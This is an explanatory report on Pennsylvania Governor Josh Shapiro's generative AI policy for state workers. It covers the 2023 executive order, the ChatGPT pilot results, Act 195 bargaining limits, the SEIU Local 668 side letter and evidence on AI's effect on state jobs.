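# Josh Shapiro on AI, state jobs and the role of unions in Pennsylvania government

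## The 2023 executive order and the ChatGPT trial, 2023 to early 2025

Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, has been governor of Pennsylvania since January 2023. In September 2023 he issued an executive order on generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. The order set out the position he has held since, that generative AI should help state employees do their work and should not replace them. His administration then gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in a year-long trial. In March 2025, as the trial ended, he made commitments to state workers in a public letter, and his administration signed an agreement on AI with one of their unions. How much his position helps a worker depends on labor law and union contracts as well as on what he says.

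### The state workforce and its unions

Pennsylvania is formally a commonwealth, so its official documents call state workers Commonwealth employees. Nearly 80,000 of them work in agencies under the governor, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Office of Administration* page. The Office of Administration (OA) runs both personnel and information technology for those agencies, so the same office leads the adoption of new software and manages the people who will use it. Not all of these employees work at desks. PennWATCH's *Employee Count by Agencies Under Governor's Jurisdiction* (2026), part of the state's public payroll record, lists 15,368 salaried employees in Corrections alone.

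Two large unions represent much of this workforce. AFSCME Council 13, the state council of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, had about 27,000 members under its state contract in 2023. SEIU Local 668, part of the Service Employees International Union, had about 10,000, many of them in social services. The Butler Eagle's *Big Pennsylvania state employee unions ratify new 4-year agreements with Shapiro administration* gave these figures in August 2023 and reported that members of both unions had approved contracts with raises of 20.25% over four years. Both contracts run to 30 June 2027. Shapiro signed his executive order on AI about a month after the second union approved its contract.

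### What the state must negotiate

State workers bargain under Pennsylvania's *Public Employe Relations Act* (1970), better known as Act 195. Section 701 requires a public employer to confer in good faith with the union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", though neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession. Under Section 702, the employer need not bargain over "matters of inherent managerial policy", such as the overall budget, the organizational structure, the selection and direction of personnel, and "utilization of technology".

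Employers have a weaker duty for policies that affect working conditions. If the union asks, the employer must "meet and discuss" such a policy and its impact. Under section 301, this means meeting at reasonable times and discussing the union's recommendations, but the employer makes the final decision.

Almost any policy affects working conditions, so the boundary between managerial policy and working conditions soon went to court. In *Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board v. State College Area School District* (1975), a school district had refused to bargain with its teachers over 21 items. Justice Nix, writing for the state Supreme Court, rejected the lower court's view that managerial policy prevails wherever the two overlap. The labor board, and then the courts, must decide case by case whether an issue's impact on employees' wages, hours and conditions outweighs its probable effect on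 the basic policy of the whole system. If it does, the employer has to bargain; otherwise it only has to meet and discuss. Unions do not always win under this test. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2020) ruled that a background-check policy for state university faculty was managerial and not open to bargaining.

Office software falls between these categories. The decision to buy ChatGPT is "utilization of technology" almost by definition. But if an agency gives it to clerks who write to benefit applicants, and managers then expect more letters a day, move the clerks to a lower-paid classification or stop filling vacancies, the purchase has affected workload, pay and job security. A union could argue under the 1975 test that the state must bargain over those effects. Negotiating over the effects of a management decision on workers, rather than the decision itself, is called impact bargaining.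 AFSCME Council 13's guide *How Does Bargaining Work in the Public Sector?* describes it as a right and gives recall rights and severance pay as examples. Section 702 requires only that the employer meet and discuss the impact, so a union that wants more has to rely on case law and cannot be sure of winning.

The 2023 contracts strengthen management's position. Article 2 of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania and AFSCME Council 13's *Master Agreement* (2023) repeats Act 195's list of managerial matters, which includes technology. So does Article 42 of the contract between the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania and SEIU Local 668 (2023). In both contracts, each side also waives the right to bargain over any other subject until the contract ends, whether or not anyone mentioned it during negotiations. On its face, this waiver rules out new bargaining over AI until the middle of 2027 unless the state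 chooses to bargain.

The unions do have procedural rights. Under Article 35 of the AFSCME contract, ten union and ten state representatives are to meet in a joint committee to discuss the impact of technology on work processes, job classifications and pay groups. The SEIU contract has a longer article on technological change, which still refers to VDTs, the video display terminals of early office computing. Management must give reasonable notice of a change and, on request, describe the tasks the new system will perform, the timetable, and any new way of measuring or supervising individuals. The two sides then discuss matters such as training and job redesign, after which the state may go ahead. The union can go to arbitration only over whether a reassignment of its members' work is reasonable, and the state can act before the arbitrator rules.

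Another article in the SEIU contract limits the state's ability to give union members' work to contractors, consultants or employees outside the bargaining unit when that would lead to layoffs, but these categories do not include software.

### Executive Order 2023-19

Shapiro signed the order on 20 September 2023 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) comes closest to a promise about jobs in its preamble, where Shapiro declared that generative AI "cannot and should never replace" the creativity, moral judgment or lived experience of the state's people. That clause is about the human qualities of Pennsylvanians in general. It does not commit the state to keeping a given number of caseworkers, and the order contains nothing on layoffs or staffing levels.

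The order's binding sections set ten core values for agencies to weigh when they develop, buy or use generative AI. One is "employee empowerment", which requires agencies to ensure that employees who use it serve the public better and improve their skills "for a changing economy". A separate section requires OA to give employees who use generative AI comprehensive training, so that they use it responsibly and are ready for the new skills their work will require. Shapiro evidently expected jobs to change, and his remedy in the order was training.

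The order also created the Generative AI Governing Board, twelve senior officials or their designees who meet monthly under the secretary of administration. They include the governor's chief of staff and general counsel, the state's chief officers for information technology, information security, data and privacy, and the deputy secretary for procurement. The Department of Labor & Industry's deputy secretary for workforce development is the member whose job comes closest to labor matters, and no union has a seat. The board reviews agencies' requests to use generative AI and makes recommendations, but it does not issue rules.

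The order mentions unions once, in the last of the board's seven listed duties. The board must give "state labor and workforce organizations", along with other outside stakeholders, the opportunity "to receive feedback or submit input" on generative AI and its use. The wording is loose, since a union would presumably rather give feedback than receive it. It also doesn't say when the board must hear from unions, so the board could comply after an agency had already adopted a tool. Act 195's duty to meet and discuss is stronger because a union can invoke it by asking.

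A union also could not sue the state for ignoring the order, because under Section 7 it creates no right or benefit enforceable against the Commonwealth, its agencies or its officers. A governor can amend or rescind the order at any time.

Shapiro's spoken remarks went further than the text. North Penn Now's *Gov. Shapiro Creates AI Governing Board* reported his argument that a complete ban on AI in government, which some other states and countries had chosen, would deny Pennsylvanians better services. He also said that AI would never replace the workforce's ingenuity and creativity, and that a tool "accomplishes nothing without a hand to wield it". His secretary of administration, Neil Weaver, was blunter in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order*, calling generative AI "an employee enhancement tool, not an employee replacement tool". These public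 statements of intent were clear, but they left open how many people the state would employ.

Within a week of the signing, OA had published a first policy on generative AI and a website for employees, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Building on Governor Shapiro's Executive Order*. In it, Weaver asked individual employees, not their unions, to suggest tools and trials to the board.

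The state then chose ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, on the board's recommendation. Shapiro and OpenAI announced the trial together in January 2024. It was the company's first agreement with a state. "Generative AI is here and impacting our daily lives already," Shapiro said in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot*. He presented the trial as a way to "serve Pennsylvanians and empower our workforce". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of learning how AI tools could "responsibly enhance state services". Staff were to use ChatGPT for ordinary office work, such as editing text, drafting job descriptions, writing code and finding contradictions in hundreds of thousands of pages of employee policy. They could not enter sensitive information, and the public would not interact with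 ChatGPT directly. The announcement did not mention unions.

### The ChatGPT pilot

The trial ran from March 2024 to March 2025, and the state published the results that month in *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). The software went to 175 employees in 14 agencies, and 136 of them gave feedback. Recruitment began in January 2024 with an email inviting everyone in OA to volunteer. The organizers picked a first group of volunteers with a range of job types, and 56 of them gave feedback between March and May. The remaining OA volunteers and people from other agencies followed in four groups from August 2024 to February 2025, and 80 of them gave feedback. Participants answered a survey every other week for about eight weeks, then an exit survey in March 2025, for a total of 599 responses. The state's user-research team also held weekly focus groups and some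 interviews.

Nearly half the participants, 48%, had never used ChatGPT before. By the end, 85% described the experience as somewhat or very positive. Writing and drafting made up 36% of reported uses, research and learning 27%, summarizing 13%, and coding and spreadsheets 8%. But participants reported using ChatGPT for an average of three kinds of task, half as many as they had expected. In the exit survey, 30% were "superusers", who relied on it consistently for many tasks, and 48% were sporadic users. Some people forgot to use it, including one who wrote of "still struggling with THINKING to use ChatGPT" after years of doing the job without it. Others had no time to learn it.

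The time saving attracted the most attention. In the exit survey, participants estimated that they spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95. *Empowering Pennsylvania's Workforce with Generative AI*, an award entry from the Pennsylvania Office of Administration, specifies that both averages cover only the days on which participants reported using the tool. Many did not use it every day. The interim figure in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *One Year After Governor Shapiro Signed Executive Order*, from autumn 2024, was also for a day of use. Employees reported saving 105 minutes on the day they had most recently used ChatGPT.

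The participants were volunteers, probably keener on the technology than their colleagues, and they tended to be between 35 and 54 with a postgraduate degree. The state warned that they did not represent its workforce and that their experience could not predict other employees' results. The 95 minutes is an estimate from memory, and nobody timed the work or checked whether the time saved went into more output, better output or breaks. The researchers acknowledged that the 4% of participants who reported never using the tool or giving it up is likely an undercount, because such people may have ignored the surveys.

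The trial's most serious weakness was that it had no comparison group. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of extra training, a lighter month or enthusiasm for a new project. The state could have formed one from the remaining OA volunteers, who waited months for their accounts while the first group worked with the tool. The result would have been much more informative if the researchers had measured both groups' work over the same weeks.

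The examples of finished work are in some ways better evidence than the averages. Companies selling technology to the state had to comply with 93 IT policies, which ran to more than 500 pages. Employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34, which they were still rewriting when the trial ended. One employee asked it to use a federal security standard to draft a policy on privileged access to computer systems, compared the draft with the state's existing policy, and chose to adopt some provisions that the state had missed.

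In another project, personnel staff built a custom version of ChatGPT to search 3,600 position descriptions when someone asked how to classify a job. Classification determines an employee's pay group, so a mistake could affect wages. The human resources employee quoted in the pilot report used the tool to sift information and get suggestions, then relied on personal expertise and consulted colleagues before deciding.

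That caution was well founded, because the software produced false information. One participant who used it for legal questions repeatedly got court cases that seemed exactly on point but either did not exist or did not contain the law described. This person wrote that on legal issues "the answers were almost never correct". Another asked for its sources and got made-up links. A third noticed that it had given made-up figures for the years of legal experience that certain state jobs required. Participants praised the tool most for writing, brainstorming and summarizing, but these were also the uses they named most often when it worked poorly.

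The state concluded that ChatGPT was "not a substitute for the nuance and experience employees bring to their work" and that using it well required a person to oversee, review and guide what it produced. This was welcome news for workers worried about being replaced, but it applied to the models of 2024 and early 2025. The researchers noted that OpenAI's Deep Research feature, which carries out longer searches with sources, had arrived too late to be included in the results. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones the state tested, which weakens any argument for keeping staff because the software makes mistakes.

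A rough calculation, which is not the state's own, illustrates the scale of the time saving. If all 175 participants saved 95 minutes every working day, the total would be about 277 hours a day. The state's contracts set a working day of 7.5 or 8 hours, and at 7.5 hours the saving would equal about 37 full-time posts. That is an upper limit because it assumes everyone used ChatGPT daily. If only the superusers saved that much each day, and they made up 30% of all 175 participants, the figure would be about 11 posts.

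An agency could use those hours to answer more calls or clear a backlog of applications, or it could decide that it needed fewer people. It could cut staff without layoffs by leaving some posts empty as employees retired. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania later estimated that about 29% of employees under the governor would reach 25 years of service within four years, which would qualify them for health benefits in retirement. Act 195 left the choice of technology to management, the contracts ran until 2027, and the executive order gave workers no enforceable rights. A union had good reason to want a written promise before the tools spread beyond a few volunteers, as they later did to some 3,000 employees.

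## The March 2025 letter and the agreement with SEIU Local 668

When the state announced the ChatGPT trial in January 2024, Steve Catanese, the president of SEIU Local 668, thought he recognized a familiar pattern of new technology putting his members' jobs at risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*, he went to state officials and proposed an agreement to protect those jobs. The two sides negotiated through a winter, evidently that of 2024–25, and Catanese was pleasantly surprised when they reached a deal.

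He had little leverage. Neither Act 195 nor the union's 2023 contract clearly required the state to bargain over AI, so the administration negotiated largely by choice.

One explanation for that choice is the trust that the two sides had already built, according to *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* by Partnership on AI. The nonprofit interviewed Catanese and officials of the Office of Administration (OA). The state's officials also expected that including workers from the start would make services that use AI more accessible and efficient. This is plausible, since a caseworker knows better than a software buyer where benefit applications go wrong. But Partnership on AI spoke only to leaders of the two parties, who had reason to present their agreement as a success.

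The union also had outside help from Michelle Miller of Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy and Cynthia Conti-Cook of Resistance Labs, who advised Catanese. They described this as a "background role" in *Bargaining Victory* (2025). Unions in Ireland and Italy that negotiated over AI relied on similar support, according to Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*. Although the article celebrates the three agreements, the organization concluded that unions will probably need more such help to design adequate long-term protection against job displacement.

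### The announcement at Carnegie Mellon

Shapiro presented the results of the trial at Carnegie Mellon University's Hamburg Hall on Friday, 21 March 2025, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) reported that evening. Miller and Conti-Cook's article gives the date as 28 March, the day Harvard published the article, and in places gives the union's number as 688 instead of 668.

Shapiro called generative AI one of the most significant technologies of the age and compared it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He said officials who tried to ban it were sticking their heads in the sand (Route Fifty, *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’*, 2025). The state planned to expand beyond its 175 volunteers from 1 June, about ten weeks after the agreement with the union, and give more AI tools to more employees.

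Shapiro contrasted his approach to jobs with that of the federal government, which was then cutting its workforce. He said that "rather than eliminating their jobs haphazardly", his administration was working methodically with state employees to make them more effective. *Shapiro touts AI program for state employees during visit to Carnegie Mellon* (Trotter, 2025) also quotes his summary of the trial: "We confirmed that this tool is a job enhancer, not a job replacer". The trial could not have confirmed that, because nobody studied whether agencies would need fewer people as a result of using ChatGPT. It recorded how volunteers used the tool, what they thought of it and how much time they believed it saved (the 95 minutes).

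Catanese welcomed the announcement but said that workers, though interested in what AI could do for them, worried about their privacy and their future and wanted to be included. He called AI a tool that needed "a human hand at the wheel" in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*. He also said that, alongside the principles in the letter, the governor "is entering into an agreement" with protections for public employees and citizens. That wording leaves it unclear whether both sides had signed by that day.

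### Shapiro's letter

Shapiro's public letter applies to Commonwealth employees generally, whether or not Local 668 represents them. It contains eight commitments, of which the state's announcement and the press coverage identify three:

- The administration will "include union-covered employees in future potential pilot programs and initiatives".
- It will adopt generative AI to improve efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI".
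- It will set up the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, in which union-represented employees and managers discuss the technology.

These accounts do not list the other five points. A week later, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers* summed up the letter as stressing "the need for proactive employee engagement". Partnership on AI calls the eight points protections and provisions for state employees, whereas the state called them "core principles" by which employees can use the tools responsibly. Some of the eight may therefore be as much about how employees should behave as about what the state owes them.

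The commitment on pilots is modest. It applies to union-covered employees but not to the union itself, and taking part in a trial gives employees no say over whether the state later buys the software. It is still an improvement on the ChatGPT trial, in which no union had an announced role.

The sentence about substitution matters most to someone worried about losing a job, and it concerns the administration's purpose. An agency could buy a tool to clear a backlog of applications, find a year later that the backlog is gone, and leave ten vacancies unfilled. It would have complied with the letter because it never had an agenda of substituting employees with AI, even though ten posts were lost. To show a breach, a union would have to prove that officials had intended to replace people from the beginning.

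### The side letter

OA and Local 668 negotiated a separate side letter, a binding written agreement that supplements the main contract between an employer and a union. It applies to the state workers the union represents, equal to about one in eight employees under the governor. Partnership on AI published the side letter as an annex to its case study.

The Inquirer quoted the clause on human oversight and reported the definition of a public employee. For most of the other terms, the fullest public summary is a short list by Miller and Conti-Cook, which describes the terms without quoting them. Because they had advised the union, they were inclined to view the terms favorably.

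The agreement defines generative AI as a tool and a public employee as a person. Catanese thought the second definition was particularly important because he wanted an employer that saw a long-term role for humans. Act 195 already defines a public employee as an "individual" employed by a public employer. The agreement's definition would make it hard for the state to list a chatbot as the holder of a caseworker's post, but it does not set how many people the state must employ.

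Partnership on AI says the idea of AI as a tool is a foundation for addressing the risk of displacement. That is a fair description, because a definition has no effect until another clause relies on it. The definition could even help management. The main SEIU contract restricts the transfer of members' work to outsiders when layoffs would follow, but if AI is only a tool, a manager who uses it to do that work has arguably not transferred it to an outsider.

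The human-in-the-loop clause requires people to "oversee, review, and guide" whatever the software produces, checking that it is accurate, fair and up to workplace standards. The state had reached the same conclusion, in nearly the same words, in its report on the trial, and the side letter made it an obligation. Miller and Conti-Cook stress that the clause involves people at every step, not only at the end, where a reviewer might simply approve the software's output.

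The review requirement is probably the term with the most direct effect on jobs, because reviewing takes labor. But it may take much less labor than writing. If a caseworker who used to write 20 notices a day can check 60 drafts, a third of the staff could review every notice. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in the Inquirer whether these reviewers get enough training to catch subtle errors. Such errors occurred in the ChatGPT trial, where the tool invented court cases that seemed exactly on point, and a reviewer with 60 drafts to check may not look them up.

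The agreement includes safeguards against disparate impact and monitoring for it. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice has worse results for a legally protected group, for example if software flagged applications from one ethnic group more often than others. Miller and Conti-Cook do not specify who does the monitoring or whether the union sees the results.

The side letter has no end date, which is an advantage over the main contract, which expires on 30 June 2027. The union's advisers saw the lack of an end date as a way to keep negotiations going after Shapiro leaves office. The terms are not permanent, because a later administration could press to renegotiate them. When the Inquirer asked Catanese about the protections, he said, "Is it fully guaranteed forever? No".

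Shapiro announced the Collaboration Group in his letter, and the side letter formally established it. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's 2026 *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, the group's members are employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, which runs the state's benefit programs. The group meets regularly, gathers employees' views and keeps in touch with OA's director of emerging technologies. It has since discussed how AI could help caseworkers.

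Miller and Conti-Cook called the group "a worker board that will oversee implementation", which overstates its authority if the state's account is right. The state described a body that evaluates uses of AI and gives employees "a greater voice". It includes managers as well as workers, and neither description includes a power to reject a tool. Agencies still send their requests to use generative AI to the Generative AI Governing Board, on which no union has a seat. The union gained a regular meeting where caseworkers can raise problems before management gives notice of a change. Under the technology article in the union's main contract, discussion starts only after that notice, when management may already have picked the software.

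### Layoffs, notice, veto and enforcement

The state, Partnership on AI, the Inquirer and the union's advisers have all described the side letter, and none of them mentions a ban on layoffs, a minimum number of posts, a notice period for new tools or a union veto. Summaries leave things out, so the agreement may still include some of these. But the omission is fairly strong evidence that it does not ban layoffs, because Miller and Conti-Cook were listing what the union had won, and a ban would have been its biggest gain. Catanese, too, spoke only of "some level of protection".

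A union veto is also unlikely, because it would surrender the control over technology that Act 195 gives the state. A notice requirement would matter less, because the main contract already requires management to give reasonable notice of technological change.

Enforcement is harder to judge. When a union believes an employer has broken their contract, it normally files a grievance, a formal complaint that can end before an arbitrator. Partnership on AI describes the side letter as binding, which suggests that Local 668 has some such remedy, but neither Partnership on AI nor the advisers explain the procedure or which clauses it covers. Some terms would be easier to enforce than others, since a union could show that an office had sent out notices nobody had reviewed but would struggle to show that managers in the Collaboration Group had ignored what they heard.

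### Forecast, intention and duty

Shapiro's remarks about AI and state jobs mix forecasts of what will happen, statements of what he is trying to do, and duties that another party can hold the state to.

| Statement | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will never replace our workers" | Shapiro's statement in the press release of 21 March 2025 | Forecast |
| AI adoption is "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI" | Shapiro's letter | Intention |
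| The state will include union-covered employees in future pilots | Shapiro's letter | Public commitment, with no known means of enforcement |
| Human workers oversee, review and guide what AI produces | Side letter | Duty |
| Employees and managers meet in the Collaboration Group | Shapiro's letter and the side letter | Duty, through the side letter |

The forecast is the boldest of these and gives workers the least to rely on. Shapiro cannot know what AI will be able to do in ten years, he will not be governor for most of the time that "never" covers, and nobody will have broken an agreement if the forecast proves wrong.

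Shapiro controls his own intention not to replace employees with AI, and his letter gives it some political weight, because a union could embarrass a governor who had signed it and then used AI to justify layoffs. But a governor with a large deficit might come to want that replacement. Sharma predicted that a government short of money could be tempted to spend less on employees and more on something else.

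Only the side letter contains duties that a union can plausibly enforce. The known ones concern how the state uses AI, requiring a person to check the output and managers to meet with employees. Catanese came closer to a promise about staffing when he said on 21 March that, however sophisticated technology became, the public would still be able to reach "skilled, trained Pennsylvania employees". If the side letter gave people a right to speak to a human, the state would need staff to answer them. Catanese's remark does not establish that the letter includes this right, and neither the Inquirer nor his advisers list it among the terms.

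### AFSCME Council 13

AFSCME Council 13, the larger of the two unions, had nearly three times as many members as Local 668 under the 2023 contracts, yet Catanese was the only union leader whom the state named among the participants on 21 March. No agreement between Council 13 and the state on AI has come to light, nor has any public comment by the council on Shapiro's letter. It is unknown whether the administration consulted the council privately. The governor's letter covers the council's members as state employees, and their main contract provides for a joint committee on technology.

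*Intro to Bargaining Over AI*, a training presentation by Ho of AFSCME's national staff, recommends contract language that would prohibit employers from using AI to replace workers or erode the work of a bargaining unit. Its other priorities include ample notice, consultation while the employer chooses what to buy, a joint technology committee, training, and a ban on using AI to monitor or evaluate employees. The side letter clearly provides the joint committee. The most important item missing from its known terms is the prohibition on replacement. Ho also observed that public employers were already using AI as a reason not to fill vacancies. Neither a disclaimer of intent nor a ban on layoffs would prevent employers from cutting staff this way.

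Local 668 hoped that its agreement would spread. One lesson Partnership on AI drew from the union was to seek broad, high-level terms and extend them to other unions by "patterning" or impact bargaining. In pattern bargaining, one union's settlement becomes the model for the next. Pennsylvania has a precedent in the 2023 contracts with AFSCME and SEIU, which the administration said had identical terms, according to the Butler Eagle. Members of AFSCME Council 13 ratified theirs first, whereas on AI the smaller Local 668 would set the pattern.

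Council 13 could ask for impact bargaining over the effects of a particular AI tool and cite the side letter as terms the state had already accepted. The waiver in Council 13's contract gives the state a reason to refuse before July 2027. After that, both unions will need new contracts and could raise AI in the negotiations.

Local 668 gave up some precision to get broad language that other unions could copy. A rule that a person must review AI output works for a payroll clerk as well as a caseworker. A limit on cases per worker would protect caseworkers better but would be of little use to the clerk.

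### Other states

Catanese told the Inquirer that, as far as he knew, Pennsylvania was the only state government to have agreed to collectively bargained AI protections with a union. Evidence from Oregon and Washington is consistent with this for 2025, but those are only two states, and Oregon may have since agreed to similar protections.

In Oregon, SEIU Local 503 proposed terms on AI on 12 March 2025, nine days before Shapiro's announcement. The union and the state did not settle them in their main negotiations. On 1 August they tentatively accepted a letter of agreement, the State of Oregon's *AI in the Workplace* (2025), under which they would reopen the contract in September for 60 days to negotiate that proposal alone. The letter was part of a wider tentative deal that SEIU Local 503 (2025) announced to its members the same day. Oregon had agreed to bargain over AI but had not yet granted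 any protection. If the talks succeeded, Catanese's claim was already out of date when he made it in 2026. Any terms they produced would last only until 30 June 2027, whereas Pennsylvania's side letter has no end date.

Washington's public employee unions were in a weaker position than Local 668, because state law generally barred them from bargaining over technology. In November 2025, Adamson described a bill to make an exception for AI, House Bill 1622, on the labor law blog OnLabor. It would require public employers to bargain over the decision to adopt or change an AI system if it affected wages or performance evaluations. A similar bill had passed the House earlier that year and stalled in the Senate. Such a law would give unions a right to negotiate before the employer adopted the tool, whereas Catanese had to ask and the state could decline.

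## AI in state offices since the agreement, 2025 to 2026

The state's wider rollout, planned for June 2025, began gradually. By autumn, about 1,500 employees had finished the training the state requires before they can use ChatGPT Enterprise or Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Another 4,100 had enrolled, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*. In April 2026, the state announced that more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI and 6,500 more were in training. Nihill (2026) repeated those figures in late September in *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*, and the state does not appear to have published newer ones.

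The number of regular users is probably below 3,000. In its April announcement, Pennsylvania described 3,000 people using the tools "in their daily work", but its *Timeline of AI Milestones* counts them as having completed the training required to begin. Some people finish a course and then rarely use the software, and nearly half the participants in the ChatGPT trial were sporadic users. Even 3,000 would be only about 4% of employees in the governor's agencies. Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 employees of its executive branch.

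ChatGPT licenses have cost the state little. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise at $25 a month each, or about $216,000 a year, and that most employees used tools that cost the state nothing extra. The $216,000 excludes training, staff time spent checking output, and the separate systems that agencies use with the public.

### What the tools do

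State policy still bars employees from entering personal or confidential information into AI tools. This limits how caseworkers can use chatbots, since most of their files consist of such information. They are more likely to notice AI in specialized systems that their department runs for them.

Since October 2025, the Department of Human Services has used software to check the documents that clients upload to support a claim for benefits. It checks whether each image is legible and relevant and tells the client about any problem. By April 2026 it had scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% of them. Mélanie Terrasse, who leads user research for the state's digital services team, told Nihill that applicants for food aid get the warning before they submit, so they can send a better copy. Government Technology's *Pennsylvania to Roll Out GenAI Tools Across State Workforce* describes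 this checking as work that caseworkers used to do.

The state has given no figure for the time this saves. If every flag was correct and each flagged document would otherwise have taken a caseworker ten minutes, which is a guess, the saving over about six months would be 20,000 hours, or the work of roughly 20 full-time employees in a department with almost 14,000. A client whose readable document the software rejects may call the office, which adds work.

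The Board of Pardons uses AI to help transfer information from handwritten clemency applications into an online tracking system. Staff have less to type, but a careful office would still check the result against the handwriting, because a misread conviction could hurt the applicant. Few jobs are at stake, as the board had 16 salaried employees in October 2026.

The Department of Labor & Industry's chatbots come closer to doing a person's job. The department rebuilt them in June 2025, one for workers claiming unemployment benefits and one for employers paying unemployment taxes. The software recognizes many ways of phrasing a question, matches it to an answer staff have already approved, and passes anything else to a live representative. Since then, the number of customers the benefits chatbot handled entirely on its own has risen by about 65%.

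That increase diverts work from staff, but the state did not give the starting number, so nobody can tell how much. Not every extra customer means one fewer call, because some would have found the answer on the website and some may have left the chat without getting what they needed.

The human-in-the-loop clause in the union's side letter covers the output of generative AI, but the unemployment chatbots do not generate answers. The state could therefore argue that the clause does not apply to them, although they take over conversations that employees might otherwise have had. It could make the same argument about the document checks, which sort images and may not count as generative AI either.

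State personnel staff use generative AI to update job descriptions and draft postings, and managers may use it to summarize interview notes. They may not use it to assess a candidate's answers or choose whom to hire, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Continues to Modernize and Speed Up Hiring* (2026), and experienced staff still review every application. The Office of Administration (OA) is also exploring AI for writing code and modernizing old software, which would bring it into the work of state programmers. More chatbots and document-processing systems are coming.

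### The Collaboration Group's first year

The state credits the Collaboration Group with one result, which concerns COMPASS, the website where Pennsylvanians apply for benefits. During 2025 the group's members discussed how AI could help caseworkers. The Department of Human Services and OA then used their suggestions in improvements to COMPASS meant to provide better customer service, speed up processing and lower the error rate in SNAP, the federal food aid program.

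This is a sensible use of caseworkers' knowledge, but the account comes from the state itself. It leaves out which improvements came from employees, whether any of them used AI, and whether the error rate fell. There is also no public example of the group persuading managers to drop or delay a tool, which would be better evidence of its influence.

The group's managers all come from Human Services, which employs just under a fifth of the salaried staff in the governor's agencies. The unemployment chatbots belong to Labor & Industry and the clemency tool to the Board of Pardons, and neither agency has managers in the group. Employees who answer unemployment questions have at least as much reason as caseworkers to want a say in which tasks the software takes over.

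### Headcount, vacancies and layoffs

State officials stress that AI has made government more efficient without eliminating jobs. The available figures are consistent with that, but they cannot rule out a small loss of jobs.

PennWatch's *Employees* (2026) lists 74,423 salaried employees and 7,464 wage employees in the governor's agencies on 15 October 2026. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Fills Critical Vacancies and Strengthens Commonwealth Workforce* reports that the state employed about 28,000 Millennials in June 2025, or 38% of its workforce, which implies a total of about 74,000. Rounding alone could move this estimate by around 2,000 in either direction, and it is unclear whether the percentage covers wage employees. The comparison makes a mass reduction unlikely, but it is too imprecise to detect the loss of several hundred clerical posts.

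Total headcount can also stay the same while individual agencies gain or lose jobs, as it would if the prisons hired 300 officers and benefit offices lost 300 clerks.

The overall vacancy rate was 7% in 2025, down from its pandemic peak, and new hires outnumbered retirements in 2024. The rate for jobs tied to permits, licensing and certification fell from 14% in early 2023 to about 5% in spring 2026. These figures suggest that the state was trying to fill posts. But abolishing an empty post also lowers the vacancy rate, so the rate can fall even when the state is cutting jobs.

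The state's hiring provides better evidence. By mid-2026 it had hired 1,350 people with federal work experience since March 2025, when Shapiro ordered agencies to recruit them. About 150 took clerical jobs and 95 became caseworkers, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *More Former Federal Employees Are Choosing the Commonwealth* (2026). To help with this recruitment, personnel staff used generative AI to find federal jobs that resembled the state's. An administration replacing clerks and caseworkers with AI on a large scale would probably not have recruited them at the same time. But the state did not report how many clerks and caseworkers left, so these figures don't show whether their total number rose or fell.

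There are no known figures on furloughs, the state's term for layoffs, for this period, and no known reports of a furlough attributed to AI. Even if there were no furloughs, agencies could have cut jobs by not refilling vacant posts. A proper test of AI's effect on jobs would compare annual counts of filled, vacant and abolished posts in job titles whose tasks AI now does with the counts for titles in which it is little used.

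The state's claim is probably true so far. But only about 3,000 employees, or one in 25, have access to the tools, and most uses are basic, so visible job losses within a year would have been surprising.

### Whether the tools are worth having, and who checks them

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on governments' use of AI, thinks the technology should be judged by "whether it creates value or not", rather than by the number of users. He told the Inquirer that governments should first find what is going wrong in their services and then ask whether AI is the best remedy.

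By that standard, the document checks look good. Unreadable uploads were delaying benefits, and the software catches them while the client can still fix the problem. The case for giving ChatGPT to office staff is less specific, but the licenses are cheap enough that it hardly needs to be strong. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, a $300 annual license pays for itself if it saves an employee ten hours a year after subtracting the time spent checking its output. The state has not published a measurement of time saved among the 3,000 employees.

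Officials and reporters still rely on the trial's figure of 95 minutes saved a day. StateScoop's *Pennsylvania expanded generative AI to 3,000 employees, with thousands more in training* and Nihill both converted it to about eight hours a week, although many participants did not use ChatGPT every day. Maddy Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Nihill that other organizations should copy the trial's clear metrics, though these were employees' own estimates.

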